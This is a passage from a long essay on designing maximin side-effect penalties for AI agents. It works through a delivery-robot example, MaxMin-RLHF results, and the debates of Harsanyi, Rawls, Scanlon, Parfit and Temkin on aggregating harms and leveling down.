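Raising λ can deter harm to several people, but the weight needed grows in proportion to the number harmed. Harming k people scores 3k − 5λ, so deterrence requires λ > 0.6k. The weight must exceed 0.6 for one person, 3 for five people and 60 for a hundred. If harming each person brings reward g and causes that person a loss of ℓ, λ must exceed gk/ℓ. Under the sum rule, k cancels, so any λ above 0.6 deters harm to any number of people.

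Alamdari and colleagues (2022) suggest reading such a weight as a "budget", the amount of reward the agent is willing to give up for others. With λ = 1, the maximin agent will give up 5 to keep one person from losing 5, and still only 5 to keep a hundred people from losing 5 each.

The designer could scale λ with the number of people present, but that would penalize the agent as if everyone had lost as much as the worst-hit person, which is too much whenever the losses are unequal. With a hundred people on the street and λ just above 60, the penalty for delaying one of them by five minutes would be more than 300.

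*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) cites earlier work by Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein in warning that the range of useful weights can be very small. Designers often start with a high weight and lower it until the agent does its job, but if they lower it in fixed steps, the agent may go straight from doing nothing to being unsafe.

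With a maximin penalty, there may be no useful range of λ. Suppose one robot faces both constructed examples, and staying at its depot scores 0. It delivers by Route 1, which scores 20 before the penalty and delays one resident by ten minutes, only if λ is below 2. It refrains from harming five people for a reward of 3 each only if λ is above 3.

| λ | Delivery by Route 1 | Harming five people | What the robot does |
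|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +10 | +10 | Delivers and harms the five |
| 2.5 | −5 | +2.5 | Refuses to deliver but harms the five |
| 3.5 | −15 | −2.5 | Does neither |

At λ = 2.5, the robot makes both mistakes. It turns down a reward of 20 to spare one resident ten minutes, but accepts a reward of 15 for making five people lose 5 each. Under the sum rule, any λ between 0.6 and 2 gives the right answer in both cases.

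Penalties that succeed in reducing harm also prevent some useful work. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents built on language models could do favors for others at the expense of an absent team. Penalizing harmful favors reduced the rate of harm in the cases designed as traps from 43.9 to 24.1 percent. But the agents also granted fewer favors, 70.5 percent instead of 77.5, and the success rate of those asking for help fell by the same seven points. A higher λ meant for crowds would prevent useful work in this way even when only one person is at risk.

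A better defense of the ceiling is that the penalty can stand in for a constraint. Lindner and colleagues note that, at a suitable weight λ, maximizing the penalized reward gives the same solution as maximizing the task reward under a limit. For a maximin penalty, the limit is on how much any one person may lose. A designer who wants only to keep every resident's wait under ten minutes has no reason to object that shorter waits go unpenalized. But few designers of a delivery robot would want only that, and those who do can set the limit directly and penalize the losses below it separately.

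### Taking unavoidable losses out of the vector

Since raising λ cannot solve the problem of a bystander who loses under every option, the designer might instead subtract from each loss the part that no option could prevent. Let uᵢ be the smallest loss that bystander i suffers under any available option. The penalty becomes λ · maxᵢ(ℓᵢ − uᵢ).

With only Routes 1 and 3 open, A's unavoidable loss is 10 and everyone else's is 0. Subtracting these unavoidable losses leaves a largest loss of 0 under Route 1 and 8 under Route 3. Route 1 then scores 20 and Route 3 scores 12.1, so the robot takes Route 1. Agarwal and Zhang propose the same subtraction for machine learning. In their example with two groups, it selects 0.3 because the largest avoidable error is then 0.03 instead of 0.21.

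This repair lowers the ceiling but doesn't remove it. Once A's ten minutes no longer count, a route that delays only B by eight minutes gets the same penalty as one that delays B, C, D and E by eight minutes each. The bulk discount also remains, because every loss in that example was avoidable.

The subtraction also depends on which options count as available. The robot could stay at its depot, and then A would lose nothing. If the designer includes that option, A's unavoidable loss is 0 and the robot chooses Route 3 again. If the designer excludes it, A's delay adds nothing to the penalty, and the robot would deliver the parcel even if every route delayed A by three hours. A sensible compromise is to compare routes by their avoidable losses, then use the full losses to decide whether the best route is worth taking.

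An option that nobody would choose can still change the result. Agarwal and Zhang describe a case with three models and two groups in which subtraction arguably leads to the worse choice. The table sets the small difference in their example to 0.01 and adds a column for the result without the first model.

| Model | Errors of the two groups | Avoidable errors, all models available | Avoidable errors, first model removed |
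|---|---|---|---|
| First | (0, 1) | (0, 0.6) | |
| Second | (0.5, 0.9) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) |
| Third | (0.51, 0.4) | (0.51, 0) | (0.01, 0) |

With all three available, the second model has the smallest maximum, 0.5. It lowers the first group's error by 0.01 and raises the second group's by 0.5. Removing the first model, which neither method would select, makes the third model the winner. A delivery company could likewise change how its robot treats residents by adding to the list a route that the robot never takes.

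The subtraction can also change whose loss is the largest. Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, predicted the incomes of white and non-white workers in North Dakota from their age. Compared with guessing the average, predictions for non-white workers could improve about ten times as much as those for white workers. Minimizing the largest avoidable error achieved 82 percent of the possible improvement for non-white workers, but it made predictions for white workers worse than guessing the average, by 74 percent of their possible improvement. Han and colleagues instead divide each group's improvement by the most it could achieve, which gave both groups 57 percent of their possible improvement. Such a division would be hard to defend for delays in minutes, because a resident whose wait can vary by one minute would count as much as one whose wait can vary by an hour.

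Finally, the designer seldom knows the unavoidable losses. Zhang and colleagues estimate each group's smallest possible error by training a separate model for that group alongside the shared one. With this method, an agent with five bystanders would need five extra policies, each trained to do the task with the least possible harm to a different bystander.

The robot's operator gains from a short list of options, because leaving an option off can make a loss look unavoidable. The baseline can excuse harm in a similar way. Krakovna and colleagues mention an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing would lead to a crash. Spilling coffee in the car is no loss compared with a crash, so the agent is not penalized for it. It would be prudent to fix the list of options before training and have someone other than the operator approve it.

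### Signs in the training logs

A designer who watches only the reward and the penalty may never notice the fault. Suppose the robot takes Route 1 at the start of training and gradually shifts to Route 3. The made-up log below gives averages per delivery, with λ = 1.

| Share of deliveries by Route 3 | Task reward | Penalty | Penalized reward | Total delay (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20.00 | 10 | 10.00 | 10 |
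| 50% | 20.05 | 10 | 10.05 | 26 |
| 100% | 20.10 | 10 | 10.10 | 42 |

The task reward rises, the penalty stays flat and the penalized reward improves. Only the last column shows that the residents' total delay has more than quadrupled, and a maximin penalty gives the designer no reason to compute that total. A flat penalty together with a rising total loss is much stronger evidence of the fault than a flat penalty alone, which may also mean that the robot has found the least harmful route.

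The learning signal also comes only from the worst-off agent. *Achieving Fairness in Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes Using Reinforcement Learning* (Ju, Ghosh and Shroff, 2023) gives a training method for the maximin objective. At each update, the method picks the agent with the lowest estimated value and computes the gradient, the direction in which to adjust the policy, from that agent's returns alone. In the street example, it would adjust the robot's policy using only A's delays. Since A waits ten minutes by either route, the penalty's gradient is zero, and the robot learns from the task reward as if there were no penalty.

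If reducing one person's loss can make another's the largest, the updates can alternate between them. *Scalable Min-Max Optimization via Primal-Dual Exact Pareto Optimization* (2025) attributes the slow convergence of such updates mainly to the missing gradients of every objective below the maximum, and shows the updates oscillating around the solution. On the street, the robot would reduce A's delay until B's was the largest, then reduce B's and let A's grow again. The designer should therefore record who has the largest loss at each update. If it is always the same person, that suggests their loss is unavoidable. Repeated alternation between two or more people suggests a tie.

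Relying on one person also makes the quality of that person's data critical. MaxMin-RLHF, a method for training language models on human ratings, optimizes for the group with the lowest reward. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) found in *SharedRep-RLHF* that it performs poorly when that group is a minority. They improved win rates by up to 20 percent when they learned what the groups' ratings have in common instead of fitting a separate reward model to each group. A robot that has met its worst-hit resident only twice has a similar problem, because the whole penalty depends on its least reliable estimate.

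A designer can find differences that the penalty missed by deleting the bystander with the largest loss from the logged vectors and recomputing the maximum. Without A, the largest loss is 0 under Route 1 and 8 under Route 3. This check doesn't help in the bulk example, because the maximum stays at 5 even after the designer deletes four of the five victims. The designer can track the total loss or the number of people harmed there instead.

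## Harming many people slightly to spare one

Route 3 delays four extra residents without helping anyone, but the extra delays under Route 2 help resident A, who loses 9 minutes instead of the 10 under Route 1. B, C, D and E each lose 9 minutes instead of none, a total of 36 minutes, so that A can save one. A maximin agent takes Route 2 because it reduces the largest loss from 10 minutes to 9.

A longer street does not change the choice, because the largest losses stay at 10 and 9.

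| Residents | Total delay, Route 1 | Total delay, Route 2 | Minutes that others lose to save A one minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 45 | 36 |
| 100 | 10 | 900 | 891 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 90,000 | 89,991 |

Route 2 can also save A very little time. If it delayed every resident by 9.99 minutes, a maximin agent would still take it, and so would a leximin agent, because the two routes' largest losses differ.

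In this example, a high penalty weight λ leads the robot to harm more people rather than fewer. Suppose Route 2 uses more battery and earns 3 units less task reward than Route 1. Its penalty is lower by λ, so the robot takes Route 1 if λ is 1 and Route 2 if λ is 5. In the second case, it gives up 3 units of reward for a route that delays four more people.

The trade can even hurt the people it is meant to protect. Suppose the short route would delay a different one of five residents by 10 minutes on each of five days. If the robot takes the short route every day, each resident loses 10 minutes over the week. If it spreads the delay every day, each loses 45 minutes. A robot that applies the maximin penalty to each delivery separately will spread the delay every time, leaving all five residents 35 minutes worse off. It would take the short route if it applied the same penalty to weekly totals.

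### Where to leave a shared object

Alamdari and colleagues show a similar trade-off in an experiment where six agents in a gridworld take turns playing with the same doll. Each agent enters at its own entry point, plays, leaves the doll somewhere for the next agent and exits where it came in. An agent loses 1 unit of reward for every step it takes. Agent 1 learns to be considerate, and the other five follow fixed policies.

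The agents trained with Q-learning, which estimates by trial and error how much long-run reward each action brings in each state. According to the preprint by Alamdari and colleagues, the other agents trained first, for 900,000 steps, which supplied the value functions. Agent 1 then trained for 200,000 steps under each version of its reward. The coefficient was 1 on agent 1's own reward and 10 on the term added for others.

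| Term added to agent 1's reward | What agent 1 does with the doll |
|---|---|
| None | Takes it away when it leaves |
| Average of the agents' values | Leaves it as close as possible to most of the agents |
| Lowest of the agents' values | Leaves it where the farthest agent has the shortest walk |
| Average of the agents' values, with no credit for improvements | Leaves it where it was, because moving it would harm agent 6 |
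| Agent 1's own future value | Leaves it at its own entry point |

Alamdari and colleagues call the third version "worst-case", a term from the theory of choice under uncertainty, but here each agent has only one value function, so the worst case is the worst-off agent. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) warned against confusing maximin as a standard of fairness with maximin as a rule for uncertain choices, calling them "two very different things".

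Alamdari and colleagues present the result only as a drawing with an arrow to each resting place. They do not report how far anyone had to walk, so readers cannot work out how many steps the majority lost for the sake of the farthest agent. The coefficients do show that, with a weight of 10 on the lowest value, agent 1 would take up to ten extra steps to save the farthest agent one step, compared with fewer than two if the same weight were on an average of six values.

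The experiment also compares levels rather than losses. A maximin penalty on losses would make agent 1 leave the doll where it was, since nobody loses anything if it stays. With that penalty, the trade arises only when every option harms someone.

In a constructed example, four people live at position 0 in a corridor and one lives at position 10. A robot has to park a shared trolley somewhere between them. Each person's loss is their distance from the trolley, compared with a baseline in which it stands at their own door. If the robot parks the trolley at position x, the total loss is 4x + (10 − x) = 10 + 3x, and the largest individual loss is the larger of x and 10 − x.

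| Position of the trolley | Distance for each of the four | Distance for the one | Total | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 | 19 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 25 | 5 |

The sum rule puts the trolley at 0 and the maximin rule puts it at 5. If 400 people lived at position 0, the maximin rule would still put it at 5, and the total distance would be 2,005, compared with 10 under the sum rule.

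The midpoint is sometimes a reasonable answer. Suppose 51 people live at one end of the corridor and 49 at the other. The sum rule puts the trolley beside the 51, so the other 49 walk the whole corridor, for a total of 490 units. At the midpoint, everyone walks 5 units, for a total of 500. Most people would probably accept 10 more units of total walking to halve the longest walk. The problem is that maximin also chooses the midpoint when 400 people live at one end and only one lives at the other.

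### Protecting groups instead of persons

The best-known use of maximin in training language models protects groups of people. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually starts with people comparing pairs of responses. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) objected that a single reward model averages over groups that want different things. They proved a lower bound on the resulting mismatch for a group, and this bound rises as the group's share of the raters shrinks and its preferences become more distinctive. In one test, the reward model's accuracy on a group was 70 percent when the two groups were equal in size and 42 percent when the other group was ten times as large.

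The method first sorts raters into groups by assigning each person to whichever of several reward models best explains that person's choices. It retrains each reward model on the people assigned to it and repeats both steps until the assignments settle. It then trains the language model in rounds. In each round, it finds the group with the lowest average reward and adjusts the language model to raise that group's reward, with a penalty for straying too far from the starting model.

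In a small test with GPT-2, 80 percent of the simulated raters wanted positive film reviews and 20 percent wanted short ones. Training with a single reward model produced positive but long reviews, while the maximin method produced reviews that were positive and short. The majority gave up little, since a short review can be positive.

A larger test used Tulu2-7B and three pairs of groups, and GPT-4 both played the raters and judged the results. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each trained model won against the original Tulu2-7B, by each group's standards. Group B is the minority in the last row.

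| Training | Pair 1: A, B | Pair 2: A, B | Pair 3: A, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 57.5, 60.0 | 54.5, 56.0 | 57.8, 55.6 |
| Single reward, equal groups | 56.0, 52.0 | 53.7, 54.0 | 55.9, 52.6 |
| Single reward, A ten times as large | 55.1, 45.1 | 54.0, 46.0 | 56.0, 45.0 |

Compared with the last row, the maximin model scored 10 to 15 points higher for the minority and no lower for the majority. But the maximin model appears to have learned from equal numbers of raters in each group, so the middle row is the fairer comparison. Against that row, the gains are only one or two points for group A and two to eight for group B. With 50 test prompts, one changed verdict moves a score by about two points. Mukherjee and colleagues later found that the method does poorly when the worst-off group is a minority, which also suggests that the comparison with the last row overstates the method's advantage.

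These experiments therefore contain no clear case of many people losing so that a few can gain. They also don't protect individuals, because the preferences of a person with unusual tastes are averaged with those of the rest of their group. A group of one would count as much as a group of a million.

In the street example, whoever defines the groups can change which route the robot takes. If A forms one group and the other four residents form another, the average delays are 10 and 0 under Route 1 and 9 and 9 under Route 2, so the robot takes Route 2. If A and B form one group and C, D and E the other, the averages under Route 1 are 5 and 0, so the robot takes Route 1.

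### What language models do without a rule

A designer might try to avoid the choice by leaving it to a language model. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 then-current models by having each assign tasks to 12 smaller language models of unequal ability over about 100 rounds. Receiving more tasks counted as having more welfare. The paper measured efficiency as correct answers per unit of cost, and fairness as 1 minus the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all shares are equal and approaches 1 when one recipient gets everything.

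| Allocator | Fairness | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| The 20 language models | 0.42 to 0.64 | 35 to 69 |
| Random choice | 0.82 | 34 |
| Whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.96 | 39 |
| Whoever has been most efficient so far | 0.25 | 122 |

The models' average fairness was about 0.5. An allocator would get that score by dividing all the tasks equally among half the recipients and giving the rest none. Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models lean toward utilitarianism, pursuing the group's total output and causing severe inequality as a result.

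The allocations were plainly unequal, but the reason is less clear. An allocator that only maximized the total should have come close to an efficiency of 122, but the best model reached 69. GPT-5-High had the lowest fairness of any model and an efficiency of only 44. Shi and colleagues also found that models ranked highly for general chat tended to follow the initial ability ratings instead of the recipients' actual results. Some of the inequality therefore probably came from poor judgment rather than a preference for higher totals.

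The allocations also shifted with the prompt. When DeepSeek-V3 had to give its reasons in a single sentence, its fairness fell from 0.59 to 0.45. Threatening the allocator with penalties for inequality raised fairness by an average of 0.08 across ten models and lowered efficiency by about 6. The benchmark concerns benefits rather than harm to bystanders, but its results give little reason to expect an agent without an explicit rule to look after whoever has the least.

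### Harsanyi's counterexamples and Rawls's reply

John Harsanyi made the classic case against giving the worst-off absolute priority. Both he and Rawls ask what rules people would choose if they did not know which position in society they would occupy. A resident who did not know which of the street's five doors was theirs would face an expected delay of 2 minutes under Route 1 and 9 under Route 2. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, holds that a rational person would go by the expected value and so choose Route 1. A person who followed maximin would compare only the worst delays, 10 minutes under Route 1 and 9 under Route 2, and choose Route 2.

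Harsanyi gives three examples of where priority for the worst-off leads:

- Two patients have pneumonia, and there is enough antibiotic for one. The first is otherwise healthy. The second has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. Maximin gives the drug to the second.
- A society can spend its surplus on teaching mathematics to a person with exceptional talent or on training a person with a severe mental disability, who would gain very little. Maximin chooses the training.
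- A very expensive treatment would slightly improve one disabled person's condition, but paying for it would deprive others of higher education. Maximin requires the treatment however many people lose their education.

All three examples apply maximin to levels, which ignores that the person who starts with the least also has the least to gain. A penalty on losses gives the opposite answers. Suppose the baseline is that each patient gets the drug. Without it, the healthy patient loses decades and the cancer patient loses months, so giving it to the healthy patient minimizes the largest loss. The mathematician and the students likewise have more to lose than the people competing with them.

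The "however many" part of the objection still applies. If the disabled person would lose 10 units without the treatment, and each student would lose 9 by paying for it, a penalty on losses would take the money from a million students. Harsanyi's examples are a problem for this kind of penalty only when the individual losses are close.

Rawls replied that he had meant maximin only for the basic institutions of a society, not for small-scale decisions such as how a doctor should treat patients. He called it "a macro not a micro principle." Harsanyi answered that the doctor's choice becomes a question of national policy if we replace the two patients with several hundred thousand, and that nobody had explained at what number of people the principles of morality should change.

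Harsanyi seems right that size alone cannot matter, though Rawls could say that institutions differ in kind from a doctor's decisions because they shape people's whole lives. Either way, a designer who cites Rawls to support a maximin penalty for a delivery robot is using the principle where Rawls said it did not apply, since choosing between two routes is a small-scale decision. A city's rules on where robots may drive, judged by what each resident loses over several years, would come closer to what he had in mind.

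### Refusing to add small harms

Better support for maximin comes from philosophers who think that small harms to many people should not together outweigh a grave harm to one. *Philosophers and the World Cup* (Bertram, 2006) quotes T. M. Scanlon's best-known example in full. Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station. Equipment has crushed his hand and is giving him extremely painful shocks. Rescuing him means shutting off the transmitter for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match with a large audience. The match will last another hour, and his injury will not get worse if the rescuers wait.

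Scanlon thinks Jones should be rescued at once, however many people are watching. Suppose Jones loses 1,000 units by waiting and each viewer loses 1 unit by missing fifteen minutes of the match. The sum rule favors making Jones wait if there are more than 1,000 viewers, while the maximin rule favors rescuing him at once regardless of the number. Bertram doubted, in a light-hearted post during the 2006 tournament, that most people share Scanlon's intuition, but it is hard to justify an hour of torture by the number of people watching a match.

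Scanlon's contractualism holds that an act is wrong if every principle permitting it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains that people may object only on their own behalf, so the strongest individual complaint decides the matter, and weaker complaints cannot be added together to outweigh it.

Refusing to add harms together still leads to Route 1, just as adding them does, if the strength of a complaint depends on what each person stands to gain or lose. Route 2 would save A one minute, but Route 1 would save B nine, so B has the stronger complaint even before anyone counts C, D and E. Only someone who gives priority to whoever ends up with the largest loss, regardless of what is at stake for each person, has a reason to take Route 2.

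Subtracting unavoidable losses makes the same comparison of stakes. A loses at least 9 minutes on either Route 1 or Route 2, while the others need not lose any. The largest avoidable loss is 1 minute on Route 1 and 9 minutes on Route 2, so a robot that minimizes the largest avoidable loss takes Route 1.

But comparing stakes can also lead to large-scale harm, as a case by the philosopher Derek Parfit shows. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's description, everyone, including a person called Blue, faces 100 days of pain. One treatment would spare Blue all 100 days, while another would spare everyone 10 days.

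| Treatment | Pain of Blue, of each other person (days) | Largest pain | Avoidable pain of Blue, of each other person (days) | Largest avoidable pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare Blue everything | 0, 100 | 100 | 0, 10 | 10 |
| Spare everyone 10 days | 90, 90 | 90 | 90, 0 | 90 |

A penalty on the largest pain selects the shared treatment, but a penalty on the largest avoidable pain selects the treatment for Blue alone, even if a million others each suffer ten more days as a result. Parfit calls this conclusion clearly false, and that seems right. So the subtraction that corrects the robot's choice on the street leads to another trade here, in which many people suffer more to spare Blue.

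### Ten minutes against nine

Refusing to add people's complaints together does support maximin in some cases. Suppose a new Route 4 spares A entirely and delays B, C, D and E by 9 minutes each. A has 10 minutes at stake and each of the others has 9, so A's individual complaint is the strongest. Contractualism and maximin therefore both favor Route 4 over Route 1, and they would still do so if a thousand residents were in B's position.

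The transmitter room case does not make this conclusion more attractive. Jones's pain differs so much from a viewer's annoyance that the viewers could hardly ask him to put up with it for their sake. A has no similar complaint against B, because both face the same sort of nuisance, and the one-minute difference between them seems far too small to determine what happens to a thousand people.

In another of Parfit's cases, either one person suffers agony for a hundred years, or a million people suffer agony for a hundred years minus a day. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contractualists have a few possible answers. They can accept that the million should suffer, or they can say that both periods of agony give equally strong grounds for complaint and use the number of people to break the tie. Utilitarians object that a day of agony is terrible whether or not it follows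 a century of it, so the two complaints cannot be equal.

A designer could copy the second answer by treating losses as equal when they differ by less than, say, two minutes. That favors Route 1 over Route 4. But it also makes a loss of 10 minutes equal to one of 9, 9 equal to 8, and so on down to zero, so a series of acceptable steps can connect a serious loss with no loss.

There is also a direct argument for adding. Gustafsson, in *Utilitarianism without Moral Aggregation*, derives the utilitarian ranking from principles that never compare one group's total with another's. His example concerns benefits, but the steps work equally well for the delays of three residents:

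1. (5, 0, 5) and (0, 5, 5) are equally good, because they differ only in which of the first two residents has which delay.
2. Moving from (10, 0, 0) to (5, 5, 0) saves the first resident 5 minutes and costs the second 5. So does moving from (5, 0, 5) to (0, 5, 5). If only individual gains and losses matter, then (10, 0, 0) and (5, 5, 0) are equally good too.
3. (5, 5, 0) and (0, 5, 5) are equally good, because they differ only in a swap between the first and third residents.
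4. (0, 5, 5) is better than (0, 9, 9), because two residents wait less and nobody waits longer.
5. It follows that (10, 0, 0) is better than (0, 9, 9).

The argument depends mainly on the second step, which treats five minutes as equally important whether they take someone from 10 down to 5 or from 5 down to 0. Someone who cares about equality will say that (5, 5, 0) is better than (10, 0, 0), and Gustafsson grants that the principle is controversial for this reason. A maximin penalty with a fixed baseline is incompatible with the principle.

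A defender of maximin could instead compare options two at a time and prefer the one in which the person who loses most, relative to the other option, loses less. Gustafsson notes that this rule, which he takes from Parfit, satisfies the principle behind the second step. But its rankings are inconsistent. The rule agrees with the first four steps and still ranks (0, 9, 9) above (10, 0, 0), since a stake of 10 outweighs a stake of 9. It therefore makes (10, 0, 0) as good as (5, 5, 0), (5, 5, 0) as good as (0, 5, 5), (0, 5, 5) better than (0, 9, 9), and (0, 9, 9) better than (10, 0, 0). This inconsistency seems a worse defect in a robot than a moderate tendency to add up harms across people.

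### Duplicating the mildly harmed

A designer can test whether an agent's choices depend on how many people it harms. The designer takes a situation in which the agent mildly harms several people to spare one person a larger loss, adds copies of the mildly harmed people to the loss vector, and lets the agent choose again. If the agent makes the same choice with ten, a hundred and a thousand copies, the number of people mildly harmed probably doesn't affect its choice.

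The test is worth running on two kinds of case, because ignoring the number of people harmed is a fault in one and arguably a virtue in the other. In the table, the agent must either let one person bear the larger loss or make everyone else bear the smaller one.

| Loss to the one, loss to each other person | Sum rule stops sparing the one | Maximin rule stops sparing the one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000, 1 | With more than 1,000 others | Never |
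| 10, 9 | With two or more others | Never |

Three precautions keep the result from misleading:

- The options should earn equal task reward. Otherwise the agent may stick with one of them for reasons that have nothing to do with the penalty.
- The copies should go into the loss vector and not onto the simulated sidewalk, where a thousand extra pedestrians would block the robot and change everyone's losses.
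- Each copy should have exactly the same loss as the original. If the agent estimates every loss separately with random errors, the largest of many estimates will tend to be too high. With a hundred people who each lose 9 minutes, and errors with a standard deviation of one minute, the largest estimate will average about 11.5. A maximin agent would then switch to burdening the person who loses 10, and the designer would wrongly conclude that it had taken the numbers into account.

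An agent that learned its policy in training also must be retrained with the longer loss vector, since its old policy reflects the old penalty. Many designers would ideally want an agent that never abandons Jones but favors two or more residents in the case of ten minutes against nine. Neither the sum rule nor the maximin rule produces such an agent, and a theorem by the economists Marc Fleurbaey and Bertil Tungodden shows how hard it is for any rule to do so.

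## Leveling down, or making people worse off for nobody's benefit

The extra delays on Route 2 save A a minute, but those on Route 3 save nobody any time. Philosophers call a change like the one from Route 1 to Route 3 leveling down, because it makes some people worse off and nobody better off. They usually raise it as an objection to valuing equality. Whether it also counts against a maximin penalty depends on how the objection is formulated.

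### Parfit's objection

The objection comes from Derek Parfit's lecture *Equality or Priority?* (University of Kansas, 1995), which Parfit (1997) condensed into a paper. It targets the view that it is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others. If that is so, it must be good in one respect when an inequality disappears, however that happens. Suppose half of a population is blind and a disaster blinds the rest. The blind gain nothing, but everyone is now equal, so the view implies that the disaster was good in one respect. Many people find this impossible to believe.

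Most egalitarians value welfare as well as equality, so they can say that blinding the sighted makes things much worse overall, even if it makes them better in one respect. Parfit (2012) replies that this does not answer the objection. A moral theory can reach the right overall verdict and still be wrong about which facts make an outcome better.

Egalitarians can avoid the leveling-down objection by holding that inequality is bad only when it results from wrongdoing. Parfit illustrates the drawback with two halves of the world that do not know of each other, one at a welfare level of 100 and the other at 200. Many egalitarians would prefer everyone to be at 140, but this view gives them no reason to, because nobody in the unequal world has done anything wrong.

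Parfit's alternative is the priority view: "Benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are." On this view, a gain of 40 for people at 100 can outweigh a loss of 60 for people at 200, even though equality has no value of its own. Parfit compares the worse off to people high on a mountain, who would find it just as hard to breathe if nobody lived lower down. Likewise, benefits to a badly off person are more urgent whether or not anyone else is better off. Blinding the sighted is therefore in no way good, because it harms people and helps no one.

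### Temkin's reply

In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, the philosopher Larry Temkin traces the objection's force to a principle he calls the Slogan, under which one outcome cannot be worse than another in any respect unless it is worse for someone. Temkin thinks the Slogan is false and gives two main counterexamples.

In one counterexample, a generation can use up natural resources and have children now, or conserve resources and have different children a few years later. If it uses up the resources, the parents are better off, and their children have no complaint because they would not otherwise have existed. Nobody is worse off, yet most people think this is the worse choice. In the other counterexample, the most evil murderers fare better in the afterlife than the saints, although nobody fares worse than they would in an afterlife that gave each person what they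 deserved. Most people would still think there was something bad about this afterlife.

The second case is more relevant to a side-effect penalty, because a robot's choice of route does not change who exists. This case seems to refute the Slogan as a general principle, but it shows only that some things can be bad without being bad for anyone. An egalitarian still has to argue that undeserved inequality is one of those things. Temkin argues that it is, because undeserved inequality is unfair.

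He also thinks the priority view leaves something out. If two groups at levels 20 and 10 rise to 2,000 and 1,000, everyone is far better off, but the gap between the groups grows from 10 to 1,000. An egalitarian can regret the larger gap while welcoming the change overall, whereas someone who holds only the priority view has no reason to regret the gap.

Temkin's reply does not justify penalizing inequality alone. He treats equality as one ideal among several, so he can call leveling down better in one respect and still call it worse in others. A penalty that measures only inequality includes no other ideal that could count against leveling down.

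### Which penalties reward leveling down

Suppose A loses 10 minutes whatever the robot does, and the robot can either spare B or make B lose 10 minutes too.

| Penalty | Losses (10, 0) | Losses (10, 10) | Effect of delaying B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total loss | 10 | 20 | Raises the penalty |
| Total of the squared losses | 100 | 200 | Raises the penalty |
| Largest loss | 10 | 10 | None |
| Gap between largest and smallest loss | 10 | 0 | Lowers the penalty |
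| Variance of the losses | 25 | 0 | Lowers the penalty |

Squaring the losses is one way to apply the priority view to a penalty, since each further minute counts more when a person has already lost more. It never rewards leveling down, because any increase in anyone's loss raises the total.

A gap penalty can reward any amount of harm if everyone is harmed equally. If the robot delays all five residents by an hour, the gap is zero. With a task reward of 20 and a penalty weight of 1, that route scores 20 and Route 1 scores 10, so the robot would choose it over Route 1, adding 50 minutes to A's wait and an hour to everyone else's.

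Economists use two principles to describe such failures. Weak Pareto requires a rule to rank one outcome above another if everybody is better off in the first. Strong Pareto requires this whenever somebody is better off and nobody is worse off. Gap and variance penalties violate both.

Maximin satisfies weak Pareto. If every loss falls, every new loss is below the old maximum, so the largest loss falls too. But maximin violates strong Pareto, since it gives losses of (10, 0) and (10, 10) the same penalty even though the second person loses more in (10, 10). It never ranks leveling down as an improvement, because the largest loss cannot fall unless someone's loss does.

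So Parfit's objection, as he states it, does not apply to a maximin penalty, because the penalty does not treat B's loss of ten minutes as an improvement. The problem is that B's loss does not increase the penalty either, whereas the sum and leximin rules, which satisfy strong Pareto for losses, both rank (10, 0) above (10, 10).

Because losses are cut off at zero, none of these rules counts gains above the baseline. Suppose one route would leave every resident better off than if the robot had stayed at its depot, and another would leave them all just as well off as if it had stayed. Both loss vectors contain only zeros, so even the sum rule ranks the routes equally. It therefore violates weak Pareto when judged by what the residents end up with rather than by their losses.

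A designer who shares Temkin's view could add a measure of inequality to the total loss, but the choice of measure affects whether leveling down can lower the penalty. Suppose the penalty is the total plus μ times the gap. An extra minute for the least-delayed resident adds 1 to the total and reduces the gap term by at most μ, so leveling down always raises the penalty if μ is below 1.

Variance has no such safe weight. With losses of 10 and 0 and a weight of 0.4 on the variance, the penalty is 10 + 0.4 × 25 = 20. Delaying B by five minutes reduces it to 15 + 0.4 × 6.25 = 17.5. A weight of 0.2 or less would remove the incentive to delay B, but with losses of 100 and 0 the weight would have to be 0.02 or less. A designer who tunes the weight using only small delays could therefore deploy a robot that levels down when somebody suffers a large one.

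### How an agent settles a tie

Indifference between the routes can be harmful, even though a human dispatcher who knew that A would wait ten minutes either way would choose Route 1 without needing a rule. An agent chooses only by its score, so when two actions have the same score, its choice depends on accidents of its programming or training.

When actions tie, code that picks the highest-scoring one often returns the first on the list, so the order in which a programmer listed the routes can determine whether four people wait. In a trained agent, the estimated scores are rarely exactly equal, and the agent takes the action whose value it happens to overestimate. Some training methods also add a bonus for random behavior, which spreads the agent's choices across all the tied actions. If the harmful route earns slightly more task reward, the agent will take it no matter how heavily the penalty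 is weighted.

The odds are poor because there are usually many more ways to harm people needlessly than to spare them all. Suppose A always waits ten minutes, and the robot can delay each of the other four residents by ten minutes or not at all. That gives 16 combinations with the same largest loss, and only one spares all four. A robot that chose at random would needlessly delay two people on average, and at least one person 15 times out of 16. With 20 other residents instead of four, its chance of sparing them all would be less than one in a million.

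A good test result also doesn't guarantee good behavior after retraining. A robot that happens to take Route 1 may switch to Route 3 when the designer retrains it from a different random start, even if the reward is unchanged.

### Equal error rates in cancer screening

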